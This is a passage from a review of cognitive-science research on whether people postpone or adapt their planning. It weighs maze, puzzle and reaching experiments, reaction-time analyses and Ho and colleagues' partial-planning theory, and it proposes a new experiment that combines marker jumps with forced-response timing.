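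The difference would also be small. At the first maze experiment's rate of about 16% per nat, the extra 0.69 nats at the left-hand square would lengthen the pause there by about 11%, or 55 milliseconds on a half-second pause.

Moves also tend to get faster along a route, because fewer squares remain to be planned and the fingers settle into a rhythm. Postponed planning would therefore appear as a move that is slow for its place in the route. Someone who plans the whole route first, as A* does, would have no such slow moves. Someone who always looks three squares ahead would take about the same time over each move in a uniform maze, then speed up once the goal was within three squares.

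### Times along a path

In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, Snider, Lee and colleagues (2015) timed every step of the scrolling-disk task. In each trial, participants climbed a 12-row triangle of disks by touching one of the two disks above the last one they had touched. Disks earned 1 to 81 points, and bigger disks earned more. At first participants saw only the bottom disk, and touching it revealed up to seven rows and started the scrolling. Participants took 991 milliseconds between touches on average. The first choice took 771 milliseconds longer than the others. Times then held steady from the third row to the seventh and fell over the last few rows.

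Snider and colleagues estimated how far ahead people looked by comparing their scores and paths with those of simulated players who looked a fixed number of rows ahead. One comparison gave about 3.5 rows when the disks scrolled fast and 5 when they scrolled slowly. A stricter comparison, using only moves that matched a single simulated player, gave about 3 rows at both speeds. Times began to fall at about the row where the end of the display came within people's estimated range.

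A fixed look-ahead predicts this. With three rows left, a person who normally looks four rows ahead has less to examine, so they can become faster without deciding anything about planning.

The shape of the fall in thinking times could also show how people look ahead. Snider and colleagues concluded that people add up every path within their range. By their count, that takes (d + 1) × 2^d operations for d rows, which is 192 for five rows, 80 for four, 32 for three, 12 for two and 4 for one. If each operation took the same time, thinking times would drop steeply at first and then level off. Snider and colleagues instead describe the fall as roughly linear and suggest that people saved a constant amount of time for each row. But they averaged the logarithms of the times, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale means that each row saved a constant fraction of the time, which is close to what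 an exhaustive search would produce. A straight line on a scale of milliseconds would fit a person who takes in a whole row at once.

There is little sign that people adjusted how far ahead they looked to suit the display. The researchers had arranged the disks so that the biggest rewards came late. A simulated player that could look at most five rows ahead did best by looking one to three rows ahead for the first five choices and five rows ahead for the next two. It earned 93% of the available points, compared with 90% for a player that always looked as far as five rows. The participants' paths suggest that they looked somewhat further ahead towards the middle of the display, but their times over those rows were level. The experiment had only six participants, two of them authors, so it could have missed a modest adjustment.

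A much larger experiment compared people with one another. Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate planning in spatial search*, hid an exit in one of several dark rooms in a maze and asked people to reach it in as few steps as possible. Players could see the walls and the size of each room from the start, but not what was inside a room until they could see into it. They had to decide which room to look into next, and a careful player could work out a good order before moving.

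Kryven and colleagues described each person's choices with a softmax model. Its temperature, τ, measures how far the person strays from the best order, so a lower temperature means better choices. They then related decision times to temperature in an experiment with 100 people and 23 mazes, each with four to ten rooms:

time for the first decision = 3,515 − 255τ milliseconds

time for each later decision = 905 + 55τ milliseconds

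People who made better choices took longer over the first decision and less time over later ones. A better planner, with a temperature of 1, would take 3.26 seconds over the first decision and 0.96 seconds over each later one, compared with 2.75 and 1.07 seconds for a worse planner with a temperature of 3. With about 2.6 later decisions per maze, the better planner would spend 510 milliseconds more on the first decision and about 290 milliseconds less in total on the later ones.

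The pattern suggests that people keep at least part of their plan from one step to the next. If they planned from scratch each time, thinking longer at the start would not save time later. If better planners were simply more careful people, they should be slow at every step. Kryven and colleagues' more detailed model separates these possibilities. In it, people who gave more weight to rooms further ahead were slower at the first decision and faster at later ones, whereas people who estimated the number of hidden squares more precisely were slower throughout.

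But temperature explains only about 1.4% of the variation in first decision times and 0.5% in later ones. The regressions also treat each decision as a separate observation, but each person has only one temperature and made about 60 later decisions. If stable differences in speed between people accounted for 10% of the remaining variation, the test statistic for later decisions would fall from 29 to about 4, which is barely significant. At 20%, the effect on later decisions would no longer be significant, but the effect on first decisions would be. The evidence for extra time at the start is therefore stronger than the evidence for time saved later.

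Even if both effects are real, they show that some people plan more at the start than others. They don't show whether the same person postpones more planning when the layout allows it, which is the question that matters for Ho and colleagues' theory.

### Matching the planning to the problem

In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) gave the same people problems that required different amounts of planning. On a phone screen, participants traced a path through a grid to collect all the gems without visiting any point twice. They could back up and try again, but they had 60 seconds. Faster solutions earned more points.

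To measure how much planning each problem needed, the researchers wrote eight versions of a simple program. The version with a depth of 1 takes the shortest path to one gem, then plans again from there. The version with a depth of 5 looks for the shortest path that collects five gems, follows it and then plans again. In some problems, going to the nearest gem leads into a dead end, so only a deeper version can succeed. A problem's minimum depth is the smallest depth at which a version can solve it.

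Eluchans and colleagues recruited 160 people and analysed the 65 who attempted at least 80 of the 90 problems. They used only the path each person took before first backing up, which they treated as the person's initial plan. In each group of problems, from depth 1 to depth 8, the model version with the minimum depth for that group was most often the best fit to people's paths. An adaptive model that always used the minimum depth described people better than any model with a single fixed depth.

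This is good evidence against a fixed habit of looking, say, three gems ahead, but weaker evidence that people decide in advance how far to look. Eluchans and colleagues point out that a person could judge the right depth from a first impression of the grid, or could start with a shallow plan and look further until a plan seemed to work, without ever choosing a depth.

Times should help here, because a deeper initial plan should take longer to make on either account. The time people spent viewing a problem didn't vary reliably with its depth, but the time they took to finish did. In the regression, going from the shallowest group of problems to the deepest added about 3.7 seconds on the smallest grids and 7.3 seconds on the largest. Some of this time went on undoing mistakes, as people backtracked about once more on the deepest problems than on the shallowest on the largest grids. People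 seem to have done much of the extra work after they had started responding. That fits the idea that people postpone planning better than it fits the conclusion that their initial plans were already deep enough.

Researchers ran a sharper test in three small pilot studies, with 14, 16 and 10 participants, using a task in which planning becomes useful at a known step. People first memorised a map of images, including which image each left or right move led to. They then made four decisions in a row to reach a goal image worth, for example, 400 points. Some goals were out of reach after one wrong turn at the start, so people had to plan from the first decision. Others could still be reached from anywhere after two decisions, so there was nothing to plan until the third. At each decision, people could also let the computer choose at random and collect 100 points. Someone who recognised that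 the first two decisions didn't matter could earn an extra 200 points by letting the computer make them.

In the version without time pressure, people generally handed over the early decisions when it was safe and took control when planning had to begin. Their reaction times rose at that step, even after controlling for practice, a change of goal, the goal's depth and the generally slow first decision. The theory predicts this pattern for postponed planning. The pattern is better evidence than a long pause alone, because the step where the pause should occur could be predicted from the map and people's own choices.

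The pilots are very small, though, and the 100 points are a strong hint that planning can wait. In a maze, people earn no points for leaving a square blank. Working out that a decision doesn't matter also takes some thought, because people have to trace the map back from the goal. When the researchers added time pressure, so that slow answers earned less, people failed to postpone planning even when they should have. If postponing were just a way to save effort, pressure should have made it more common. More likely, people had no time to work out that they could wait.

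The preprint *Delayed Planning in Human Decision Making* reports two further studies with a task of this design. People were able to delay planning optimally, and they got better at it with experience. In the pilots, though, most people's decisions about when to start planning changed little over 20 attempts at each goal. If the improvement holds up, it suggests that people learn from many similar problems when to start thinking. This is one way a good habit could be mistaken for meta-planning.

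### Getting the thinking done first

People sometimes do thinking early that could wait. In *Pre-crastination and path planning*, Angleton, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) showed 40 students five of the numbers 1 to 6, scattered over a screen. The students could study the display for as long as they liked. When they pressed the spacebar, the missing number appeared, and they clicked on all six in order as fast as they could.

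The students thought about the missing number before its turn came. Under Ho and colleagues' theory, they had good reason to wait. If the 5 is missing, for example, its position makes no difference to the first click. But when one of the numbers from 2 to 6 was missing, the first click took 0.79 seconds, while later clicks averaged 0.67. When the 1 was missing, the first click took 1.23 seconds. A model in which people find the missing number before or during the first click explained about 55% of the variation in the average student's times. Two models in which people wait until the number's turn explained almost none.

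Angleton and colleagues call this cognitive frontloading. In a second experiment, they replaced the spacebar with the trackpad so that the delay couldn't come from moving the hand between the two. The first click was still slow. In a third, all six numbers were visible from the start, and the first click was faster than the rest.

That last result rules out a general delay in getting started. But people may still have looked at the 5 because a number that suddenly appears on a screen tends to draw the eye, rather than because they had chosen to settle its position early. Nothing new appeared in the third experiment, so the change removed both the distraction and the uncertainty.

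Frontloading was also the better strategy here. Based on the researchers' count of the steps in each method, finding the missing number during the first click gave the shortest total time. The students had to click on all six numbers, so they could not plan for a click they never made. In a maze, by contrast, a person who plans every square in advance may plan for squares they never reach.

The two theories also disagree about memory. Ho and colleagues argue that people have a reason to keep plans short, because detailed ones take up memory. Angleton and colleagues argue that unfinished tasks take up memory, so there is a reason to deal with them at once, and they cite an experiment in which people walked down an alley to fetch two buckets. Most people picked up the near bucket on the way out and carried it to the far one and back, and they did this more often when they also had to remember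 a list. Each argument could be right for some tasks. A person who can see the whole maze doesn't have to remember what they have left undone, because they can still see the walls when they get there.

A pause in the middle of a sequence can also have causes other than postponed decisions. In *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex links abstract planning to motor execution* (Alejandro, Ikink and colleagues, 2026), 50 people in a brain scanner saw two coloured shapes, each standing for a pair of symbols. They had 4.5 to 7.5 seconds to work out the four-symbol code before typing it. The researchers expected people to store the code as two pairs and to slow down before the third key press, which begins the second pair.

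People did slow down before the third press during their online training, but in the scanner that press wasn't reliably slower than the second (p = 0.258). Alejandro and colleagues suggest that practice had removed the pause. The shapes fixed the whole code in advance, and people had several seconds to prepare it, so a pause before the third press would probably reflect the time needed to recall the second pair, not to decide something they had left open. Someone who knows their whole route through a maze might similarly hesitate at each bend as they recall the next stretch.

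Longer preparation sped up only the first press; the later presses were no faster after 7.5 seconds of preparation than after 4.5. So when people have fully prepared a sequence, extra thinking time at the start may not shorten the later times, even though the plan lasts. The time saved at later steps in Kryven and colleagues' mazes probably depended on people still having decisions to make.

### Clicks instead of seconds

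Because a pause can have many causes, some researchers use tasks that make people's thinking visible. Kryven and colleagues mention experiments in which people uncovered the rewards on a map before choosing a route across it. In one such task, called Mouselab-MDP, participants moved a spider across a web in three steps. Each spot on the web held a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, hidden until the participant clicked on it, and each click used up three seconds.

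The clicks carry much more information than the moves. This web has eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion possible orders in which to click on the spots, so two people who take the same route may have considered very different things. Clicks also show what a person looked at, which reaction times do not.

People used their clicks well. On average, they earned about 5 points more per trial than they would have by clicking at random, and about 1 point less than the best strategy would have earned with the same number of clicks. When the big gains and losses came at the first step of each path, people checked the start of several paths, but when the big ones came at the end, they followed one path to its end before trying another. When the researchers let them click anywhere, many began with the final spots and worked backwards.

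These experiments are the clearest evidence so far that people adapt their thinking to the structure of a task, but they support a kind of meta-planning closer to optimal stopping than to Ho and colleagues' theory. In the web task, people decided what to look at next, and when to stop, based on what they had just found. They stopped sooner when one path was well ahead of the next best, although they responded to that lead less strongly than they should have. They could not have chosen the right number of clicks in advance, because it depended on rewards that were still hidden.

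People did their clicking before they moved, so the task also can't show whether they would have left some of it until later. Clicking differs somewhat from thinking, because uncovering a hidden number is a way to collect information, whereas someone looking at a maze already has all the information and has to work out what follows from it. The three-second delay makes it obvious how much time each click takes, so people may ration their clicks more carefully than their thoughts.

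The 2022 maze experiments by Ho and colleagues, in which people uncovered hidden obstacles by moving the mouse over them, are closer to ordinary planning. They explained the results by supposing that people build the simplified picture of a maze that best balances the quality of the plan against the number of obstacles included. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* raises an objection much like the regress: to find out exactly which obstacles matter, a person would first have to plan with all of them, which is more work than keeping them all in mind.

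The proposed alternative needs no such comparison. A person starts with an almost empty picture of the maze and imagines a route to the goal. They follow it one step at a time, checking each step against the real maze. When an obstacle blocks the route, they add it to the picture and plan again. Obstacles that haven't mattered for a while fade from memory.

The just-in-time model predicted which obstacles people would uncover better than the theory of Ho and colleagues did, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in the two mouse experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74. The two were nearly tied in predicting memory for obstacles, so a separate experiment was designed to distinguish the models. People predicted which of five buckets a ball would land in after bouncing through a set of obstacles. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles that made no difference to which bucket it landed in. A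 person who kept in mind only what mattered would leave these out, but people remembered them well. The just-in-time model's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with people's memory, and the rival model's predictions had a correlation of −0.65.

This is a problem for the idea that people leave out whatever won't affect the next decision. The people in these experiments seem to have thought about whatever they came across in their imagination, relevant or not. However, the just-in-time model is about what people postpone while imagining. In the maze experiments, people planned their route before they began to move, so the results don't tell us whether they would put off some of the imagining until they were moving.

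The model implies that reaction times can differ even when the maze, and so its planning cost, is the same. Suppose two routes look equally good at first, but an obstacle blocks one of them near the end. A person who happens to imagine the open route can set off at once, while a person who imagines the blocked one has to find the obstacle and plan again. Showing people the same maze several times, with other mazes in between, could reveal whether their reaction times vary in this way and whether the longer ones occur when they first imagine the blocked route.

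### Time people mean to spend

All of this work infers from behaviour how people divide their thinking, but *Planned vs. Actual Attention* (Avoyan, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) asked people directly. The 62 participants saw pairs of simple games, in which two players each choose between two options and a table gives the payoffs. For each pair, they had ten seconds to look at the games and ten more to decide what share of an unspecified amount of time they wanted for each game. Later they played the games with no time limit, while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each one.

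The correlation between planned and actual shares was −0.017, indistinguishable from zero. About three quarters of participants were off by more than 10 percentage points on average, and every participant was off by at least that much on four or more of the 11 pairs.

Avoyan and colleagues attribute the mismatch to which features of a game people can see at a glance. When people planned their time, they gave more of it to the game with the larger payoffs. When they played, the size of the best payoff had no clear effect on their time, but they spent about 8 percentage points more time on a game in which both of their options were defensible than on a game with only one sensible option. They had overlooked this distinction when planning, probably because it takes some thought to notice.

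The same difficulty arises in a maze, where nobody can see at a glance whether a tangle of passages matters for the first move.

The result is weaker evidence against meta-planning than the correlation suggests, partly because the two shares measure different things. A person with limited time should spend it where another second helps most, which may well be the game with the larger payoffs, while a person with unlimited time can give each game as long as it needs. Avoyan and colleagues gave people a reason to plan well by having them play one pair under the limits they had chosen, but the total turned out to be 90 seconds. People needed about 8 seconds for a typical game, so even a split of 90% to 10% would have left enough time for both. Participants didn't know the total when they chose, so it can't explain their errors, but it meant they never experienced the consequences of a bad plan.

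People may also control their thinking well without being able to say in advance how they will do it, just as they can catch a ball without predicting how many steps they will run. Ho and colleagues' theory requires only that people direct their thinking to where it helps, and the share of time they say they will spend is a poor measure of that. If people can't predict how they will divide their time, however, that does count against the everyday sense of "planning to plan", in which a person considers a problem and consciously sets aside time for it.

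How much a misjudgement matters depends on the game. In a second experiment, 40 people could change their choice at any time during 60 seconds, and Avoyan and colleagues paid them according to their choice at a randomly selected second. In one game, where each player preferred a different way of coordinating, the share choosing the second option rose from 12% in the first few seconds to 56% at the end, so someone who set aside too little time would probably have chosen differently with more. In a game where both players preferred the same outcome, the share stayed roughly constant, and misjudging the time would have made no difference.

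## Experiments that interrupt a plan or fix the time for thinking

People who solve a maze undisturbed decide for themselves where to go and when to stop and think, so a pause at a junction may come from confusion or tiredness rather than postponed planning. Experimenters can rule out these explanations by intervening at random, because a computer's random choice doesn't depend on how tired or confused the participant is. Some researchers have moved people to places they hadn't planned for, and others have fixed how long people have to think.

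### Moving the marker

In their second maze experiment, Ho and colleagues moved people in the middle of a route. They extend their airport example to a person who is packing and suddenly lands in the terminal. That person would quickly know to pick up a boarding pass if their plan already covered the terminal, but would otherwise have to stop and think. The pause after the jump should therefore show how much people had already planned.

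Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk, who each played 64 rounds for a dollar plus a bonus of $1.28. The 32 mazes were rotated and mirrored versions of four mazes on a 12-by-12 grid, with eight versions of each. Each participant played every maze twice, once without interruption and once with a jump, in which the program moved their marker to a random square. The jump came at a random step between the first and the number of moves in the shortest route. The marker disappeared for 750 milliseconds, and the participant could move it as soon as it reappeared. The reaction time ran from the marker's reappearance to the next key press.

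Suppose two people land on the same square, one from close by and one from the far side of the maze. The shortest route from there and the number of squares A* would examine are the same for both. If the person from the far side pauses longer, either their plan covered the square less well or the jump itself slowed them down. This is a better comparison than the one between 50 different mazes. But the program could randomize only the square, not how well a person's plan covered it, and poorly covered squares tend to be far away.

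### How far the new plan departs from the old one

To predict the pause, Ho and colleagues computed the best partial plan from the square before the jump and from the square after it, using the softmax equations of their theory. They then measured how far the new plan departs from the old one:

D = sum over squares s and actions a of p′(a, s) × ln[p′(a, s) / p(a, s)]

p(a, s) = π(a | s) ρ(s)

Here p describes the old plan and p′ describes the new one. As before, π(a | s) is the planned probability of action a on square s. The new term is the occupancy ρ(s), the share of future time that someone following the plan would spend on square s, with later moves counting for less. Ho and colleagues call D the partial-plan divergence. Unlike the planning cost in their first experiment, it gives more weight to squares the person will probably visit.

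Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the divergence splits into a part for where the person will be and a part for what they will do there:

D = divergence of ρ′ from ρ + sum over squares s of ρ′(s) × divergence of π′(· | s) from π(· | s)

Suppose only two squares in a maze matter, X and Y. A person would spend 90% of their time at X and 10% at Y under the old plan, and 10% at X and 90% at Y under the new one. The part for location is (0.9 − 0.1) × ln 9, or 1.76 nats. If the old plan chose actions at random at Y and the new plan always chooses the same one, the part for actions adds 0.9 × 1.39, or 1.25 nats.

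Only the 1.25 nats are new planning. Someone who already knew the right move on both squares would have nothing left to work out after the jump, but their divergence would still be 1.76. This assumes that occupancy is counted from the marker's current square, which Ho and colleagues' description suggests but doesn't state. The measure therefore mixes replanning with the change in position, and the effect of position will usually grow with the length of the jump.

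### Plan divergence against distance

Ho and colleagues used the same kind of regression and likelihood-ratio test as in their first experiment, this time with a term for each maze as well as each person. The competing predictors were the length of the shortest route from the new square, the number of squares A* examines from there, and the number of those it hadn't already examined from the old square. In a supplementary analysis, they added the straight-line distance of the jump.

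| Measure | Test statistic | Test statistic with distance added |
|---|---|---|
| Plan divergence | 24.70 | 4.79 |
| A* squares from the new position | 0.25 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |
| A* squares not already examined | 2.80 (not significant) | 5.38 |
| Length of the shortest route | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Distance of the jump | not included | 15.83 |

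The main analysis strongly supports the theory. Plan divergence predicts the pause, and none of the three search-based alternatives does. The observed times are about 230,000 times as probable under a regression that includes plan divergence as under one that omits it.

Adding distance reduces that figure to about 11. Plan divergence remains significant at the 5% level, but distance is now the stronger predictor. The coefficient for plan divergence falls from at least 0.0012, calculated from the test statistic and standard error, to 0.0007, so distance accounts for roughly half of the apparent effect. The count of new A* squares also becomes significant, but its coefficient is negative, meaning that people paused less when A* had more new squares to examine. No search theory predicts that, so it probably comes from correlations among the measures, like the odd coefficients in the first experiment.

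Distance isn't a model of how people decide, so Ho and colleagues treat it separately, but a measure can explain a result without being a model of decisions. Eye movements, for example, take time even though they don't explain how anyone plans. In the supplement, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that future work has to separate planning, meta-planning and other processes. This is more cautious than their conclusion in the main text that partial planning explains the reaction times.

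The supplementary analysis could also underestimate the effect of partial planning. In the Four Rooms simulation, the best partial plans were most detailed for the part of the path just ahead, so the distance of a jump partly measures how far it takes a person beyond their plan. Ho and colleagues' computed plans also only approximate people's actual plans, so if people plan partially, distance could pick up the part of the effect that the computed plans miss. Westfall and Yarkoni's warning about imperfect controls weakened the case for planning cost in the first experiment, but here the same problem could hide an effect of planning. The data are compatible with both a substantial effect of partial planning and a very small one.

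### What distance could stand for

The simplest possibility is that when the marker vanishes and reappears elsewhere, people have to notice it and move their eyes to it. The coefficient for distance is about 0.01 per square, so a jump of ten squares lengthens the pause by about 9% compared with a jump of one. On a pause of 600 milliseconds that is about 55 milliseconds, which is plausible for a longer eye movement or a slightly slower search.

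Distance could also be a proxy for attention, which can move without the eyes. To study how attention spreads over a maze while people plan, Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues reanalyzed two data sets from Ho and colleagues' 2022 study and ran a new laboratory experiment, using an eye tracker to check that people were not simply moving their eyes. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers then predicted one obstacle's rating from the ratings of the others, ranked by their distance from it.

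In the first data set, the coefficients were 0.26 and 0.29 for the two nearest obstacles and −0.13 for each of the two farthest. People who noticed an obstacle tended to notice its neighbours and overlook distant ones, even after the researchers controlled for how relevant each obstacle was to the route. The new experiment gave the same pattern, with 0.19 for the nearest obstacle and −0.29 for the farthest. So people seem to take in some irrelevant parts of a maze just because they are next to relevant ones.

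A marker that reappears nearby may therefore be among walls the person has already noticed, whether or not those walls mattered to their plan. They would respond quickly, and the theory would wrongly attribute their speed to the plan. This is only an inference, because da Silva Castanheira and colleagues measured what people noticed while planning, not where their attention went as they moved.

A reviewer of the study suggested that people might instead trace the route through the maze with their attention, which would then spread along the path and not outwards from a point. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues replied that people often noticed relevant obstacles far from the route, which tracing alone can't explain, though they accept that people may also do some tracing. The difference matters for the jumps because attention that follows the path is hard to tell apart from a partial plan.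 Walls don't stop attention that spreads like a spotlight, so an experimenter can use them to distinguish it from a partial plan.

For example, the marker could reappear one square away but across a wall, in a passage that the planned route never enters. People should respond quickly there if they rely on a spotlight of attention, and slowly if they rely on a partial plan. At a distant doorway on the planned route, the predictions reverse. Ho and colleagues' existing data might also help separate the two explanations. They measured the straight-line distance between the old square and the new one, which is the relevant distance for moving the eyes or attention, but they could also count the moves between the squares. If the number of moves predicted the pause better, that would favour planning.

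### What people did with the gap and the warning

The program hid the marker for 750 milliseconds but left the maze visible, which may have changed what people planned. They could use the gap to think about passages near the goal that they would need from almost anywhere in the maze, and the measured reaction time does not include that thinking.

People also had reason to expect jumps, which came in half of the rounds, on average about halfway along the route. Someone who planned the whole route at the start would never use about a quarter of their planned moves. After a few rounds, a sensible participant would plan less far ahead than in an ordinary maze. Ho and colleagues computed the partial plans with the same settings as in their first experiment, apparently without allowing for the jumps.

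Familiarity could matter as well, since each of the four original mazes appeared 16 times in various orientations. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* interrupts people more mildly. They learn routes to some objects in a grid world, then fetch other objects from new starting points. People reused stretches of their old routes more than search algorithms did. Depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying another, reused the old route 39% of the time. Breadth-first search, which examines all nearby squares first, never did. If participants in the maze experiment recognized a rotated maze after a jump, they may also have headed for a route they remembered.

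### Reaction times as habits

Random jumps protect the result from the effects of habit. In Wong and colleagues' experiments on reaching around barriers, people newly given a line to follow kept waiting about as long before moving as they had without it. In a follow-up, 12 people began with the line and started moving after 350 milliseconds. Their reaction time rose to 390 milliseconds when the line disappeared and fell only to 375 when it came back, so they kept more than half of the added delay even though they had already done the task faster.

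They were again using the line, since their hand movements matched it even more closely than in the first block. Wong and colleagues conclude that when people started moving was a habit, separate from how they planned the movement. They also cite an experiment in which people started simple straight reaches about 90 milliseconds later when the experimenters mixed them with curved ones, so the easy movements took on the timing of the hard ones.

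Such habits can't produce the link between plan divergence and the pause after a jump, because the program chose each landing square regardless of earlier rounds. But they can weaken the link. If people settle on one typical pause for all jumps, their pauses after easy and hard landings will differ less than the thinking those landings require. The same applies to the first maze experiment, which mixed mazes that require a lot of planning with mazes that require little. So the true relation between planning and thinking time may be stronger than estimated in the regressions.

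### Fixing the moment of response

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing when people respond. *The forced-response method* (Lee, Sellers and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the person always responds at the same predictable moment, while the experimenter varies how long before that moment the stimulus appears. This produces a curve showing how accuracy rises with processing time.

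Under forced response, people know exactly when to answer, but not how long they will have to look. With a deadline, they know they have little time and can switch to a quicker strategy. In the older method of sounding a signal at an unpredictable moment after the stimulus, they don't know when they will have to answer. Lee and colleagues tested forced response on 126 people who had to report the direction of an arrow with other arrows on either side. Two rectangles filled up over two seconds, the arrows appeared at some point in the last second, and people pressed a key when the rectangles were full. Changes to the task that usually affect reaction times when people answer freely had similar effects on accuracy here, so the method seems to engage the same mental processes.

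Lee and colleagues, like Wong and colleagues, cite a reaching experiment in which people waited longer than they needed to before moving. Ten people reached for a target that could appear in any of eight places. When they could choose when to start, they began moving 212 milliseconds after the target appeared, on average. In the forced condition, they heard four tones half a second apart and had to start moving on the fourth. The target appeared between 0 and 300 milliseconds before the fourth tone.

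The analysis assumes that a person who starts before the movement is ready goes in a random direction, and that a person who starts afterwards goes the right way 95% of the time. If Φ(t) is the probability that the movement is ready by time t, then

accuracy at time t = 1/8 × [1 − Φ(t)] + 0.95 × Φ(t)

One participant's movements were ready after 132 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 19. The formula gives 54% accuracy at 132 milliseconds, where Φ is 0.5, and 93% at 170 milliseconds, where Φ is 0.98. Yet when free to choose when to start, this person waited 201 milliseconds on average. Across all ten participants, the average gap between being ready and starting was 78 milliseconds.

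People may wait before moving to be safe, because the time a movement takes to prepare varies from one attempt to the next, and someone who always started at the average preparation time would start too early half the time. Weinberg objected that people take longer over harder tasks, which seems to require that the start depend on whether the movement is ready. Haith, Pakpoor and Krakauer, who ran the experiment, replied in *Response to Weinberg Journal Club* that people sometimes started too early and went the wrong way, which would be unlikely if readiness triggered the movement.

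If people choose when to start separately from how they prepare, a longer pause before a hard maze may reflect how long they expect to need. The pause would then be a worse measure of computation, but choosing it based on expected need would also be a simple kind of meta-planning, like raising a decision threshold for a maze that looks difficult.

Nobody knows how large the gap between being ready and starting is in a maze, where people pause for a second or more instead of a fifth of a second. *How much time to figure out how to get where?* suggests that people don't always need all the time they take to plan. People in the study spent about 10 seconds planning a route, and messages that made the task seem urgent shortened their planning without making their routes longer. The time actually available and the time people had to wait had no detectable effect on how long they planned. Planning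 time that changes with apparent urgency but not with real limits is hard to reconcile with the idea that people divide their thinking time carefully. But people may also have done some planning while they traced the route, and the similar route lengths don't prove that the extra thinking was useless.

### Choices under time limits

*Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (Ortega and Stocker, 2016), which Ho and colleagues cite for treating reaction time as information cost, limited how long people had to decide and measured their choices. Ortega and Stocker gave 30 people puzzles in which six patches of black and white circles surrounded a central pattern of three circles. People had to colour the three central circles so that each patch matched at least one of them in colour and position. Only one of the eight possible colourings was right for each puzzle. People practised on four puzzles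 with ten seconds for each attempt, then had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds in the test.

The model is the softmax rule with a learned starting point:

P(y | x) = P(y) exp[β U(x, y)] / Z(x)

P(y) is how likely a person is to pick answer y regardless of the puzzle, U(x, y) is how good y seems for puzzle x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The inverse temperature β depends only on how much time the person has. With little time, β is small and people fall back on their usual answers.

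Suppose someone picks a favourite answer 30% of the time by default and each of the other seven 10% of the time. The right answer is one of those seven, with a value of 1, and the rest have a value of 0. The model gives these probabilities:

| Inverse temperature | Right answer | Favourite answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% |
| 4 | 86% | 5% |

The model fitted people's choices closely, with an average error of 0.035 bits. A version without the learned starting point, like the softmax that Ho and colleagues use, had an error of 0.050. The fuller model may fit better partly because it has seven more parameters per person to fit to the data. But people seem to fall back on habits when they are short of time. *Action history influences subsequent movement via two distinct processes* reports a similar effect in wrist movements, which drifted further towards a frequently used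 direction when people had 150 milliseconds to prepare than when they had 500. Both results favour a learned default over the random one in Ho and colleagues' planning cost.

Ortega and Stocker also found that the inverse temperature rose roughly with the logarithm of the time available. Going from 1.25 to 2.5 seconds therefore raised it about as much as going from 2.5 to 5. This goes against accounts in which thinking time is proportional to the inverse temperature, and gives some support to Ho and colleagues' decision to compare planning cost with the logarithm of the reaction time.

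This result is limited evidence because people saw only a handful of puzzles many times over and probably learned to recognize them. The test included a fifth puzzle, the most common practice puzzle with its colours reversed, and people didn't learn its answer. Someone in a new maze can't rely on recognition.

The experiment also didn't test meta-planning. People didn't know how long a puzzle would last until a signal one second before the end, so they couldn't decide in advance how much to think. Ortega and Stocker point out that their model doesn't meet the conditions for rational meta-reasoning, in which people use what they know about their own resources. Their experiment showed that less time leads to choices that carry less information. Ho and colleagues make a reverse inference, from a longer pause to more information.

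A later experiment controlled the time for thinking to find out what people prepare. In *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* (Schach, Lindner and Braun, 2022), 19 people in a brain scanner saw one, two or four possible targets, each of which took two to four button presses to reach. After a delay, a signal revealed which target to go for. In a control condition, people learned nothing about the target until the signal.

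During the delay, people could plan a sequence for every possible target or just remember the targets and plan later. With one or two possible targets they responded faster than in the control condition, which suggests that they had prepared, but with four they were no faster. Activity in planning areas of the brain rose with the number of targets and the length of the sequences, and a model in which people prepare several sequences at once explained this activity better than one in which they only remember the targets. The number of button presses had no detectable effect on reaction time, so reaction times alone would not have revealed all of the preparation.

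### A design that combines jumps with fixed times

An experiment could combine jumps, which show what a person has prepared, with forced responses, which show how much processing a move needs without the influence of habit. People would look at a maze for one, two or four seconds. Before they could move, the marker would disappear and reappear on a square that the experimenter had picked. Four tones would sound, and people would have to press a key on the fourth, 0.2 to 1.5 seconds after the marker reappeared. The experimenter would measure how often people chose the right direction at each processing time.

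The mazes would come in pairs, built like the fork in the example that illustrated the theory. In both mazes of a pair, the best route goes left and through the same distant doorway. In one, the other direction is nearly as good, so people have to look at the doorway to make the first choice. In the other, going left is so clearly better that the doorway makes no difference to that choice. After the jump, the marker reappears at the doorway. The distance, the remaining route and the time for thinking are the same in both mazes, which differ only in whether the doorway mattered for the first move.

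| Account | Doorway that mattered for the first move | Same doorway when it did not matter | Nearby square behind a wall, off the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial plan that suits the task | Right direction early | Right direction late | Late |
| Whole route worked out in advance | Early | Early | Late |
| Fixed look-ahead that stops short of the doorway | Late | Late | Late |
| Attention or eye movements | Late | Late | Early |

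Of the accounts in the table, only the theory of Ho and colleagues predicts a difference between the two doorway columns. If the other direction is worth 0.5, as in the original example, the difference is only 0.69 nats, or about a tenth of the pause. If it is worth 0.9, the person has to be more than 90% sure of the right move at the doorway before going left looks better, and the difference grows to about 1.3 nats. As with pauses at later steps, this prediction holds only if people keep their earlier plans.

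In half of the rounds, the experimenter could also tell people how long they will have to look at the maze. This could help people who decide in advance how to use their thinking time, for example by ignoring the doorway when they have only one second, but not people who search until time runs out. If people made better first choices when they knew how long they had, with viewing time held equal, that would be direct evidence that they plan their thinking.

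Jumps would have to be rare, perhaps one round in eight, so that people had no reason to prepare for them. With 64 rounds each, collecting as many jumps as Ho and colleagues got from 60 people would take 240. Some jumps should land on a marker with an arrow that people just follow, which leaves them nothing to plan. If distant jumps slow people just as much in those rounds, the extra time goes into finding the marker.

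## Thinking time in online chess

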